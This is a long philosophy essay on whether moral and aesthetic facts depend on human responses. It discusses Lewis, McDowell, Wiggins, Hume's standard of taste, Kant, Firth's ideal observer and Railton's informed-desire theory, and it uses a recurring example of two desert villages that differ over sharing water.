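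McDowell accepts that colours and values relate differently to our responses. In *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), he writes that values are linked to responses that are "not merely elicited but merited." A tomato is red if it makes us see red in good light, but an act that makes us indignant might not deserve our indignation.

### Causing a response and meriting it

Theories on which an act need only cause the response are reductive, because they identify moral facts with psychological ones. The best known is Lewis's, which concerns value in general and not only moral wrongness. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) holds that, roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing a thing is desiring to desire it. An addict may desire a drug without valuing it, because she wishes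 she did not want it. Lewis calls his theory subjective but denies that it makes whatever we think about value true, since we are seldom in ideal conditions. He admits that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different.

Jesse Prinz defends a theory that reduces morality to emotions. He thinks blame corresponds to different emotions depending on who has done what. For example, an act that seems to violate the natural order arouses disgust when someone else commits it and shame when we commit it ourselves.

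David Wiggins and McDowell give non-reductive theories, which keep an evaluative word on the right-hand side of the formula. In Wiggins's theory, which he called "sensible subjectivism", that word is "appropriate". Roughly, a thing is good if and only if it calls forth or makes appropriate a certain sentiment of approval, given the responses that human beings are actually capable of. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, illustrates what the word adds with the example of slavery, which merited outrage even when most people were incapable of feeling any.

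Both kinds of theory have problems. If an act is wrong because it causes disapproval, the disapproval may be unwarranted. People have felt sincere disgust at interracial marriages, and that disgust did not make the marriages wrong. If an act is wrong because it merits disapproval, we need to know what "merits" means. The obvious answer is that disapproving of the act would be right, but "right" is one of the words the theory was supposed to explain.

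Koons objects that reductive theories get the explanation backwards. A reductive theorist has to say that an act is wrong because it would anger us, but we might think that it angers us because it is wrong. Koons cites Christine Korsgaard's argument against evolutionary accounts of morality. Even if our moral instincts were strong enough to make us miserable whenever we ignored them, we might decide that they had no legitimate claim on us and wish to be cured of them. A theory of those instincts would explain our conduct without justifying it.

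A reductive theorist can answer that better conditions would remove the unwarranted responses. Disgust at mixed marriages might disappear in someone who was well informed and could vividly imagine the lives of the people involved. This answer is promising for some cases, but Koons doubts that it works in general. A committed defender of animal rights would probably still condemn the painless killing of animals for food even with full knowledge and a vivid imagination, while someone else in the same conditions would not, because people's feelings already reflect their moral beliefs and upbringing. The theorist cannot require the subjects to have the correct moral beliefs, because that is another version of "whatever it takes to get it right". If the subjects had no moral beliefs at all, Koons thinks their responses would be too crude to settle much. However, the claim that the two people would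 still disagree is a guess about psychology, since nobody has tested people in ideal conditions.

### Is the circle a problem?

Most non-reductive theorists accept that their formula is circular but deny that this matters. Wiggins says that the quality of being funny and our being amused are "made for one another". We can hardly explain what it is to be funny without mentioning amusement, or what amusement is without mentioning funny things. Jaffro thinks that such a circle is harmless because it makes the connection between the two explicit, and that it is quite different from slipping a sense of the comic into the conditions.

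This approach also gives a good account of some moral disagreements. On Wiggins's view, utilitarians and Kantians agree that to call an act wrong is to say that it merits a certain response, but they disagree about which acts merit it. Both can therefore know what "wrong" means, as they seem to. If "wrong" simply meant "fails to produce the most happiness", a Kantian who said that an act was wrong although it produced the most happiness would be misusing the word.

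The trouble is that realists can accept this formula too, just as they can accept the one about what merits Mary's approval. Spencer Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, gives a clearer view of what is at issue by separating three questions, which he adapts from Gideon Rosen:

- What is it to be blameworthy?
- What makes a person blameworthy?
- Why does that make a person blameworthy?

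The natural account of what it is to be blameworthy is that it is to be worthy of blame. One possible account of what makes a person blameworthy is that they acted wrongly out of ill will. Smith argues that somebody can accept the natural account and leave almost everything important in the debate about response-dependence undecided. For feelings to play a serious part, they probably have to help explain why ill will makes people blameworthy. A response-dependence theorist might say that it does so because of something about human blame, whereas an opponent would say that ill will deserves blame whatever human beings are like.

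López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, raises a related problem for McDowell, whose view he thinks can be read in two ways. On one reading, values are real, but McDowell has not answered Mackie's charge that they would be too strange to believe in. On the other, McDowell has answered the charge but put the reality of values in doubt. McDowell replies that Mackie's charge concerns people who recognise a value. Mackie found it strange that something in the world could give such people a reason to want it, so defenders of real values need not claim that values also move people who are blind to them. McDowell adds that human eyes are only contingently sensitive to differences in the wavelength of light, and that this does not threaten the reality of colours.

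This reply explains how values can be real even though some people do not respond to them. It does less to explain how a thing can call for a response, which bothered Mackie. McDowell relies on the idea of responding rationally and doesn't try to reduce it to anything else. His view then looks rather like Scanlon's, on which reasons are basic, and it is hard to say how much human feelings contribute.

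LeBar's *Response-Dependent Realism* treats this closeness to realism as an advantage. LeBar distinguishes modest realism, on which moral judgments can be true or false, from robust realism, which adds that their truth does not depend on anyone's responses. Response-dependence theorists who call themselves opponents of realism do not oppose the modest kind. LeBar also argues that a well-made response-dependence theory can do a good deal to meet the concerns behind robust realism, so the two may be closer than they seem. One reason to think so is that robust realists must also explain what makes disapproval appropriate. If they say that some acts simply merit it, they have explained no more than Wiggins has. But they at least have a definite view about whether the merit depends on us, and response-dependence theorists need one too.

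### What wrong acts have in common

One argument for bringing in feelings starts from the variety of wrong acts. Prinz lists lying, stealing, polluting, insulting, vandalising and other acts, and asks what they share "other than the fact that we frown on all of them". If the answer is nothing, naturalists who want wrongness to be independent of our responses must, awkwardly, identify it with a long list of unrelated features joined by "or".

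The argument also matters for the comparison with colour, because Locke's account of colour has a rival. *Response-Dependence Theories*, an encyclopedia article, explains that "red" may refer to a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light. The way red things look would then help people to learn the word without being part of what it refers to. A naturalist could similarly say that "wrong" refers to a natural property that exists whether or not we disapprove of it, and that our disapproval helps us to pick it out. But this works only if most of the things we disapprove of have some such property in common.

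Wrong acts may have something in common besides our response to them. Most of the acts on Prinz's list hurt people or deprive them of something they need, and a utilitarian would say that this is why we frown on them. Kauppinen answers for the response-dependence theorist that even if all wrong acts did cause unhappiness, this would be what makes them wrong, not what their wrongness is. That answer may be correct, but anyone who gives it gives up the claim that wrong acts have nothing in common except our response. Non-naturalists can accept that wrong acts have no natural feature in common except our response, but deny that this supports response-dependence. Shafer-Landau, for instance, thinks that wrong acts share the property of wrongness.

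Koons replies to the argument from variety that our responses to wrong acts vary too. If those acts share only our response to them, there should be one response that they all share. After Chinese soldiers had killed almost everyone in a Tibetan monastery, a surviving monk expressed deep sadness at the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people might feel anger, bitterness or disgust at the same killings, and none of these responses seems inappropriate. We can also be rightly angry about incompetence that is not immoral, so if every act that causes anger, disgust or sadness were wrong, innocent blunders would be wrong too. Koons concludes that something other than our emotions determines what is wrong, and that our emotions are various human reactions to it. He thinks these objections apply equally to theories on which wrong acts merit an emotion.

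Prinz's view that blame covers a range of emotions answers part of this objection, since blame can then involve anger in one case and disgust in another. His view still has to distinguish blame from irritation at a clumsy waiter. Perhaps the difference is that when we blame others, their conduct angers us and would make us feel guilty if it were our own. Most people who drop a tray feel foolish rather than guilty. The monk's sadness is harder to fit into this account, although he seems to have been sad because he already thought that the soldiers had done something terrible. If so, his sadness depended on a moral judgment and is a poor candidate for what makes such judgments true. But anger at the soldiers may depend on a moral judgment in the same way, which would make it an equally poor candidate.

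Koons thinks that creatures without concern for one another would never have developed a morality, and that sympathy helps us notice suffering. But what people need in order to have a morality may differ from what makes a particular moral claim true. People who care about each other could work out rules that protect everyone's interests, and a rule's success in protecting those interests would not consist in anybody's feelings about the rule.

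### Whose feelings count in Desert B?

If S is the community where the act takes place, refusing water is wrong in Desert A and right in Desert B, even though travellers need it equally in both. A lone villager in Desert B who thinks refusing is wrong would then be mistaken. If S is instead the speaker's community, the woman from Desert A and the man from Desert B are both right, and once again they do not disagree.

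If S is human beings generally, the verdict depends on how people would respond in conditions C. Most people who watched a traveller die beside a working well would probably disapprove of the villagers who refused to help. If so, refusing is wrong in both deserts, and the people of Desert B are mistaken in the same way as a village of colour-blind people who insist that ripe and unripe tomatoes are the same colour.

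But human beings might not all respond alike. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this the problem of nonconvergence. If half of humanity sided with Desert B even in the best conditions, human beings in general would share no response, and the theory would imply no verdict unless it was again restricted to smaller groups. Going by the majority is a reasonable way to settle what "red" applies to, because little matters there except that people use the word in the same way. It is much less clear why a majority's feelings should decide whether a traveller has a claim to water.

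Wiggins and McDowell would ask whether refusing merits disapproval, and a split in people's feelings doesn't settle that. They could hold that refusing does merit disapproval and that the people of Desert B fail to see this. McDowell accepts that a person can be right about such a question and still be unable to persuade everyone, and that those who remain unconvinced are not always to blame.

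## Whether judgments of beauty can be correct

People more readily accept that beauty depends on feeling than that morality does. Yet they argue about films, follow critics' recommendations and wince at songs they used to love. If people can be mistaken about beauty even though it depends on feeling, then a theory that ties morality to feelings need not imply that all moral opinions are equally good.

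Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) starts from two conflicting common-sense views. One is that there is no disputing about tastes. A belief can be false because it is about something beyond itself, but a feeling of pleasure refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand readers can respond to a poem with a thousand different feelings without any of them being wrong. The other is that some rankings are absurd. Hume thought that anyone who put John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, level with Milton might as well say that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. People treat all tastes as equal only when the works being compared are close in quality.

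Hume thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, as the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison. Many readers today would rank Bunyan higher. So a strong sense that a ranking is absurd can come from fashion, and Hume needs a way to tell when it does.

### The key in the barrel

Hume thinks the rules of art are general observations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. The Italian poet Ariosto pleases readers despite his improbable plots and constant interruptions, because he writes clearly and inventively. Hume says that if the interruptions themselves turned out to please readers, they would not be faults, and critics would have to give up the rule against them.

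However, some people's pleasure is better evidence than others'. A man with a fever does not trust his palate, and Hume thinks that people can be unfit to judge beauty in a similar way. This gives a version of the response-dependence schema with good critics as the subjects. Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to illustrate what makes a good critic. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, except that one tastes a little leather and the other a little iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

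Hume compares finding the key to finding a general principle of art. Suppose a bad critic feels nothing when he reads a fine passage. We can show him a principle, illustrate it with examples that he admits move him, and then show that it also applies to the fine passage. Hume thinks the critic must then conclude that the fault is his own. If nobody had ever stated the principle, his taste would have been just as poor, but this would have been harder to prove.

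The key shows that the kinsmen detected leather, but Hume also needs it to show that leather makes wine worse, and somebody with an equally fine palate might enjoy it. *Aesthetic value, moral value, and the ambitions of naturalism* (Railton, 1998) opens with a modern story that has the same limit. A sceptical journalist secretly mixed two wines and gave the cup to professional tasters in Germany. The first taster noticed, named one of the wines and guessed at the other. This is impressive evidence that he could tell wines apart, but a machine might do that without being able to judge which wine is good.

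The philosopher Stanley Cavell objected to the story on different grounds, as WGBH's *Is Wine Tasting Junk Science* (2014) reports. He thought the kinsmen's ability to name what they notice and get others to notice it too vindicates them, and that discovering the cause at the bottom of the barrel does not. Hume partly agrees, remarking that many people who would miss a fine stroke by themselves can enjoy it once someone points it out. This also helps explain how criticism could improve someone's taste and not just their ability to predict what experts will say.

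### True judges

Hume says a true judge of beauty has five marks. The first is delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. The second is practice, because a first reading is hurried and confused. The third is comparison, because someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire any brightness of colour in them. The fourth is freedom from prejudice, which includes setting aside friendship with the author and imagining oneself in the position of the audience the work was meant for. The fifth is good sense, which a judge needs to follow how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose. Hume says the "joint verdict" of people with all five is the true standard of taste and beauty.

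Such people are rare, and those alive at any one time may share the prejudices of their age. Hume therefore gives great weight to the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in Paris and London, under different governments and religions. A bad poet can be popular for a while because he has powerful friends, but they won't help him with foreigners or later generations. Hume thought it absurd to rank Bunyan with Addison, but many later readers have preferred Bunyan, which suggests that Hume's own judgments can fail the test.

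Scholars disagree about whether the judges' verdicts are true on Hume's view. Some read him as saying that beauty is a disposition to please good critics, so that even a poem nobody has read could be beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* doubts this reading, because Hume held that verdicts of taste are sentiments and that sentiments are neither true nor false. Some sentiments would still be better than others, because better-informed and less prejudiced people have them. Benders (2001), in *Hume's Of the Standard of Taste*, quotes the error theorist Mackie's remark that once we have standards, an evaluation in relation to them can be true or false in a "perfectly simple, literal, down-to-earth sense". But this doesn't explain what makes one standard better than another.

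### Differences without blame

Even good judges sometimes disagree, and Hume identifies two sources of disagreement for which neither side is to blame. One is temperament, which changes with age. A reader may prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Hume says that we choose favourite authors as we choose friends, and that no standard can decide between such preferences. A critic would be wrong only if he condemned every kind of writing except the one that suits him.

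The other source is the customs of one's own time and country. Readers in Hume's day had to make an effort to accept ancient stories in which princesses carry water from the spring. Hume did not fault the poet for such scenes, but he thought most readers would still enjoy pictures of familiar life more.

Hume does not extend this tolerance to morals. He thinks a poem that describes vicious conduct without marking it as vicious has a real flaw, even if we excuse the poet because of the age he lived in. He gives two reasons for the difference. Theoretical opinions change all the time, and it takes only a little imagination to enter into someone else's, but it takes a violent effort to approve of what one has long condemned. Also, a man who is confident that his moral standard is right will refuse to corrupt his feelings to please a writer.

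Both reasons explain why people resist foreign morals, but neither shows that they are right to. Suppose Desert B has a song praising a guardian who turned travellers away from the well. A visitor from Desert A could get used to the tune but not to the praise. The people of Desert B might be just as unable to enjoy a song about a guardian who gave the water away, and just as confident in their judgment. Hume's essay shows the danger of such confidence, since he condemns the morals of the Koran in a few dismissive sentences and seems never to wonder whether he is prejudiced himself.

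His moral philosophy offers a better answer, because it distinguishes a person's own interests from a more general point of view. We can find an enemy's fortifications beautiful because they are strong, while wishing that somebody would knock them down. Similarly, when someone calls a man "vicious" and not just "my enemy", he expects his whole audience to share his feeling, so he has to speak from a position they could share. A villager who approves of turning travellers away only because he owns part of the well is not speaking from such a position.

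### Two objections to Hume

Hume identifies good critics by the five marks, none of which mentions admiring the best art. He can therefore avoid the circle he seems to fall into, of defining good critics as those who admire the best art and the best art as what good critics admire. Following Peter Kivy, many recent commentators think the real problem is a regress. To decide whether a critic is delicate enough, or has made the right comparisons, we seem to need further judgments of value, and then judges of those judgments.

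Hume answers that whether someone has the five marks is a question of fact. This is convincing for some of them. We can find out whether a critic is the poet's brother or has read other epics, and asking someone to detect the taste of a key left in a wine barrel is a reasonable test of delicacy. Good sense is harder to test. Hume also says that the best way to identify a delicate taste is to try it on works that many nations and ages have admired. This is circular, because the classics then help to identify the critics who endorse them. The problem is less serious because most of Homer's admirers have been ordinary readers, whose approval is some independent evidence, although many of them learned from critics and teachers what they ought to admire.

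The other objection is that an ordinary reader who enjoys pulp thrillers has no obvious reason to care what true judges enjoy. Hume replies that delicate taste is "the source of all the finest and most innocent enjoyments" and that everybody agrees it is worth having. He adds that nobody can be satisfied with himself while he suspects he is missing something.

But Hume admits that very inferior work pains people who know the best, so a reader who refines her taste by learning to appreciate Milton may stop enjoying ballads. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much she would come to enjoy Milton, and some people may not enjoy him much. Hume's reply gives anyone who would enjoy more after some practice a reason to refine their taste, and that is probably a lot of people, but it gives much less of a reason to someone whose pleasures would stay the same or shrink.

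### Kant's demand

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant held that somebody who judges a thing beautiful claims more than this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains, he agreed with Hume that such a judgment rests on pleasure. The pleasure has to be disinterested, meaning that it neither depends on wanting the object nor makes one want it. Unlike somebody who merely likes a dish, somebody who calls a rose beautiful thinks that everyone who sees it ought to take pleasure in it. No rule can prove her right, because no description of the rose guarantees that it is beautiful.

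Hume treats what good judges have enjoyed over the centuries as evidence about beauty. Kant does not base his demand for agreement on this evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* quotes him as saying that a person who finds something beautiful does not count on others to agree because they have often agreed with him before, but "demands it from them". *Autonomy and Community in Kant's Theory of Taste* points out that Kant also wanted people to develop their own taste, even if it put them at odds with those around them. So on his view, a reader cannot settle what is beautiful by looking up what the critics said.

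One person's pleasure doesn't obviously justify such a demand. Kant's argument that it can starts from ordinary perception. When I see a green square, my imagination organises what my senses take in, and my understanding supplies the concepts *green* and *square*. When I find something beautiful, the two cooperate in the same general way without settling on any concept, and I feel this "free play" as pleasure. I am entitled to expect everyone to agree that the square is green, so I must also be entitled to expect them to share whatever makes such agreement possible. Kant thinks free play involves nothing more.

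The standard objection is a dilemma. If free play occurs in all perception, we should find everything beautiful. If it occurs only sometimes, it requires more than ordinary perception does, and a shared capacity to see green squares does not show that people ought to share this further response. Henry Allison defends Kant's argument by saying that it only needs to show that demands for agreement can be legitimate in general, not that any particular demand is. This rescues the argument by weakening it, since it no longer shows that a woman who admires a rose is entitled to expect agreement about that rose.

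Harbin, in *Universality Without Normativity*, rejects the common reading of Kant's demand as a claim about how other people ought to respond, and argues that Kant's theory is plausible only without it. If Harbin is right, Kant is less useful to anyone who hopes to get a moral "ought" out of feeling. On the common reading, Kant accurately describes how strong a judgment of beauty can feel, but the dilemma gives us reason to doubt that he justifies it.

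### Beauty as a match

Peter Railton develops Hume's side of the argument. As Benders explains, Railton thinks Hume was describing the "infrastructure" of aesthetic value. This consists of features of objects, such as the colours of an autumn leaf or the rhythm of a lullaby, and the sensory capacities and sentiments that human beings widely share. For Railton, beauty is a "robust and general match" between the two, which allows people who encounter the object to have experiences they seek for their own sake.

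Whether a plant is nourishing depends on human digestion but not on what anyone thinks about the plant. Similarly, whether a melody suits human hearing depends on what people are like and not on their opinions about beauty. It is still not attitude-independent, because it involves how people are disposed to respond.

Railton's account also includes both causing a response and meriting one. A small child can delight in a leaf without any concept of beauty, and in that case the leaf's features simply cause the pleasure. Aesthetic concepts come later, along with the idea that an object may merit a response because of its beauty. Since people's capacities differ, perhaps nothing matches everybody's, and Railton accepts that there can be several good tastes. This explains the differences in taste that Hume considered blameless.

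Benders objects that art can irritate, shock, shame or disgust us and still be valuable, so its value cannot consist in a match with our capacity for enjoyment. Railton can reply that people seek out harrowing plays for the experience, which can be worth having without being pleasant. But Benders points out that Railton also describes a work's value as a balance of its beauty-making features against its ugly or indifferent ones. That description is much less plausible for a painting of a massacre than for a lullaby.

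One could also doubt that beauty depends on our responses at all. Watkins (2012) calls response-dependence the dominant view of aesthetic value and argues that its dominance is largely without foundation. Watkins rejects, among other beliefs, the belief that only this view can allow for better and worse responses. The barrel example suggests why one might reject it. The leather was in the wine whether or not anyone could taste it, and a realist can say that good critics likewise detect a merit the poem has whether or not anyone notices it. So the existence of expert critics does not show that beauty depends on our responses.

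### From beauty to morality

Railton's moral theory has a similar structure. According to *Naturalism and realism* (2026), a course handout on his work, he holds that moral properties are objective but relational, and that there is no one valid moral code. Railton also draws on Kant's aesthetics to ask whether duty rests on norms "all the way down", and Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms* reports that he suggests it does not. If every rule needed another rule to determine when it applied, nobody could follow one. People can see that a melody is beautiful without applying a rule, and perhaps at some point they have to see what a promise requires in the same way.

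The value of a melody depends on what it offers to people who hear it, whereas moral rightness, on Railton's account, depends on the interests of everyone an act may affect, including people who never form a view about it. The handout adds that, for Railton, an act can be morally right for a person who has no reason to do it. The thriller reader's question is therefore harder in the moral case, because a traveller's life may depend on someone who doesn't care what good judges think.

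Many philosophers would say that realism is less believable about beauty than about morality. In *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim*, Hanson examines five arguments for this view and concludes that it is much harder to justify than people have assumed. If Hanson is right, we cannot dismiss the comparison between beauty and morality just by saying that beauty is obviously more subjective.

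Beauty at least shows that a standard can depend on human feeling and still leave room for training and expertise. To apply Hume's method to Desert B, we would consult people who know other customs, understand what thirst does and have no share in the well. If these judges condemned refusing water, the villagers would be wrong in much the same way as a prejudiced critic. But if the judges disagreed, Hume's tolerance of different tastes would be little help. A reader who prefers Ovid and a reader who prefers Tacitus can each read the author they like, but the villagers must either give the traveller water or refuse it.

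## Moral truth fixed by informed wants

Hume trusted practised critics because experience had corrected their feelings. Other philosophers have applied the same idea to wants. A woman who wants to drink from a well, not knowing it is poisoned, would stop wanting to if she found out, and it would be odd to base what is good for her on the uninformed want. So these philosophers tie what is good or right to what people would want after idealisation, which removes their ignorance and sometimes other faults.

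Anyone who builds such a theory has to make three choices. The first is whose wants go in, which might be one person's, everybody's or those of an imaginary spectator. The second is what to correct, since people can be ignorant, unimaginative, biased or inconsistent. The third, if several people's wants go in, is how to combine the results. If w₁ to wₙ are the wants, C is the correction and F is the way of combining them, the moral truth is whatever comes out of

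F(C(w₁), C(w₂), …, C(wₙ)).

Each of these choices can change the answer. Suppose ten villagers mildly prefer to keep their water, one traveller desperately wants a drink, and nobody is mistaken about anything. The villagers should refuse if a majority vote decides the matter, but they should give him water if the total strength of everyone's wants decides it. If only the villagers' wants count, they should refuse under either method.

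### Firth's ideal observer

Firth's theory avoids the problem of combining different people's wants by making moral truth depend on how an ideal observer would react. He gave this observer six characteristics, mostly exaggerated versions of what people look for in a good judge.

The observer knows every non-moral fact, because we don't trust the verdict of a judge who doesn't know what happened. Its knowledge cannot include the moral facts, or the theory would be circular. It knows even facts with no bearing on the case, such as the geology of a distant planet when it judges a theft, because deciding which facts are morally relevant is partly a moral question. A person can know that a famine killed ten thousand people and feel almost nothing, so the observer is also "omnipercipient", meaning that it can imagine every event and experience as vividly as if it were present.

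The next two characteristics exclude partiality. The observer is disinterested, so it has no special stake in any particular person or thing. It is also dispassionate, so it is free of emotions such as jealousy and personal hatred, which can distort a judgment even when the judge has nothing to gain. The fifth characteristic is consistency, which stops the observer from condemning an act and later approving of an exactly similar one. Finally, the observer is normal in all other respects, because a being with the first five characteristics could still care about nothing and so have no reactions for the theory to use.

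*Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory ties moral truth to a mind while still letting people disagree. On this theory, the woman from Desert A and the man from Desert B contradict each other because both are talking about the same observer.

This defence works only if all ideal observers would react alike, and it is not clear that being "normal" guarantees this. Some normal people care more about loyalty and others more about fairness. Two such observers might know everything about a son who hides his criminal father from the police, have no stake in the case, and still react differently. Firth could say that an act is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it, but then hiding the father might be neither wrong nor definitely permissible. If he described the observer's temperament more exactly, he would need a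 reason for choosing that temperament, probably a moral one.

A less serious, practical worry is that nobody can tell how an omniscient being would react, so people will just attribute their own opinions to it. Firth's theory is about what makes moral claims true, and people can still approximate the observer by learning more facts, imagining the consequences and leaving decisions to someone without a stake in them.

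### Lonnie and the milk

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) starts from the wants of actual people, and from what is good for a person rather than what is right. His main example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves milk because it is familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear liquid would soon make him better and also help with his homesickness.

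Railton imagines an improved Lonnie, called Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, and who reasons faultlessly about how to get what he wants. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to be in Lonnie's position. He doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because Lonnie may need different things. For example, Lonnie could use more information, but Lonnie-Plus has no use for it. Lonnie-Plus knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids and what would happen if he went without them, and he would probably want Lonnie to want them. In Railton's summary, a person's good is roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing."

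So far this resembles Lewis's theory of value. But Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie and his situation, including his dehydration, his digestion, his tastes and the drinks he can get, make clear liquids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wants do not. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to drink clear liquids because of these facts. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a perfectly informed physicist who assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a uranium sample. Her estimate is one fifth because that is the objective probability, which does not depend on her estimate.

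This reverses the usual order of explanation in such theories, and it is the main reason Railton can call himself a realist.

The reversal may not remove the dependence on attitudes. Lonnie's body has many features, including his shoe size, and dehydration seems to stand out as bad for him because he would want to avoid it if he understood it. If so, his attitudes still help determine which facts matter, even though the facts explain that particular want.

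Railton argues that a person's real interests, as opposed to his beliefs about them, explain what happens to him. Tad, another traveller in the same state as Lonnie, wants clear liquids and perks up after drinking them, while Lonnie stays listless. Lonnie can also learn what to drink without understanding why it helps. Suppose he drinks the milk, feels worse, and then notices a sign for 7-Up, another familiar drink. He buys several bottles and feels better by morning. After a few such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never have heard of dehydration. Railton does not think this process is reliable. People can live their whole lives without discovering some of their deepest interests, and they can learn from their culture to want things that are bad for them.

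A fully informed person might also want something cruel. Railton accepts that some people may be made in such a way that they can't flourish without unpleasant things. He prefers to say that such things are good for those people but morally bad, so he needs a separate account of what is morally right.

### From one person's good to what is right

Railton says that moral judgment mainly concerns cases where more than one person's interests are at stake, and that it does not automatically favour the strongest party. He therefore identifies moral rightness with what is rational from a social point of view, which is what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. "Rational" here just means effective in achieving ends, and the ends are what is good for each person in the sense that clear liquids are good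 for Lonnie.

Like utilitarianism, the theory adds up benefits and favours the largest total, but it does not assume that happiness is the only benefit. Railton therefore needs another way to compare one person's interests with another's. He asks people to imagine being each person in turn and to say in which position having that person's interest satisfied would matter more to them. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly similar and stable answers, and he admits that this is a strong assumption. It is plausible when one person needs water to survive and the other wants to wash a cart, but less so when one wants solitude and the other wants company.

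Railton also thinks facts about rightness can explain events. If a roof collapses under snow, a builder may explain that the rafters ought to have been thicker. The "ought" is informative because roofs are meant to stay up and thin rafters make them fall. Similarly, a society that neglects the interests of one group is liable to unrest, even if everybody in it believes it is just. The group may become alienated or stop cooperating before anyone concludes that the arrangement is unfair, and its resistance can push the society to take the group's interests into account.

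Railton does not claim that history guarantees progress. He points out that plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for centuries. He expects the pressure to work best on rules against violence, theft and promise-breaking, because almost everyone can commit these acts and suffer from them. He expects it to work less well on social hierarchy and duties to help strangers.

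However, unrest seems to depend on power as much as on neglected interests. A group that can strike or rebel will win concessions, while a group with equally important interests but no means of resistance may win none. The pressure could then produce a balance of power rather than equal consideration. Railton recognises the problem for children and future generations, who cannot organise, and replies that other people can come to include those groups' interests among their own. This does happen, but it is a different mechanism from unrest, so the history is weaker evidence for his account of rightness in particular.

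He does not claim to prove that account. He offers his definitions as reforms and concedes that people can still ask whether something that meets those definitions is really good or right. The reason to accept them is that they fit what people use moral words for and help to explain what happens. This leaves open whether they give a person who doesn't care about others any reason to act.

### Why correct wants at all?

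In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the robust realist Enoch asks why theories of this kind appeal to informed wants rather than the wants we actually have. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to replace the battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve the watch. Similarly, we have a reason to correct our wants if they detect what is good, but it is unclear why we should correct them if they make things good.

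A theorist could answer that corrected wants give more believable results. Enoch thinks this is ad hoc, since one can adjust almost any theory until it gives the results one hoped for. Another answer is that people already try to find out more before they trust their wants. Enoch replies that they do this because they assume there are independent facts about value to discover. He makes an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise our ideas about value. Sobel observes that this exception covers several of the best-known defenders of idealisation, including Railton and Lewis.

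Sobel also gives a direct answer, which is that idealisation is meant to give people a "perfect forecast" of each option, a phrase he borrows from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she imagines it, but the actual marriage would be different, so she needs information to find out whether she wants the marriage she would get.

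He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. A careful tester would have the person clear her palate between flavours and would vary the order, so that toothpaste did not spoil the first one. The tester can do this without knowing which flavour the person will prefer, and without believing that one flavour is best independently of her liking it. The only fact already there for the corrections to aim at is what each flavour tastes like.

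Enoch did not think this settled the matter. He begins his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, by observing that these theorists usually count only some of our actual responses.

Sobel's answer seems good, but it justifies only some corrections. It explains why a person should know what an option is like and imagine it vividly, but not why she should be impartial. A father who would let two strangers drown to save his son may foresee both outcomes perfectly. Firth's observer would set aside any special attachment to the boy, and the reason for that correction cannot be that the father misunderstands what he wants. Sobel limits his defence to theories of well-being, which do not need impartiality. A theory of moral rightness needs some further justification for it.

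### Could anyone know enough?

A perfect forecast may also be impossible. Connie Rosati, David Velleman, Don Loeb and Sobel all raised versions of this problem between 1988 and 1995. Sobel's example is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, a person would have to experience each one as somebody who had never kissed anyone, which she could no longer do after the first.

Whole lives raise the same difficulty. Part of the experience of living contentedly in a remote village may be not knowing what one is missing. Someone who also knew what it was like to be a diplomat in ten capitals could not experience that life as the villager does. She might forget each life before trying the next, but then she could not compare them at the end. If her memories came back, she would judge the villager's life with a diplomat's tastes.

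Railton suggests that we could reach the fully informed person by small steps. We have a fair idea of how Lonnie's wants would change if he learned one fact about milk, and a long series of such changes might add up to Lonnie-Plus. Railton notes that this works only if the order of the changes does not affect the final result, which he calls a big "if". The example of first kisses suggests that the order sometimes matters.

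Railton's better reply is that facts about Lonnie, not the wants of Lonnie-Plus, determine what is good for Lonnie. If that is right, Lonnie-Plus is just a device for describing those facts, and it matters less whether he could exist. The reply is convincing for dehydration, where a few facts are enough. It is less convincing for the choice between the village and the diplomatic service, because it is hard to say which facts make one life better for a person without asking which she would prefer. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for someone, and perhaps this is often true of whole lives.

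### Would informed people agree?

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), relies on agreement instead of Railton's addition. On his view, a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and a coherent set of desires. Smith claims that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If so, F is unnecessary, because C(w₁) to C(wₙ) are all the same.

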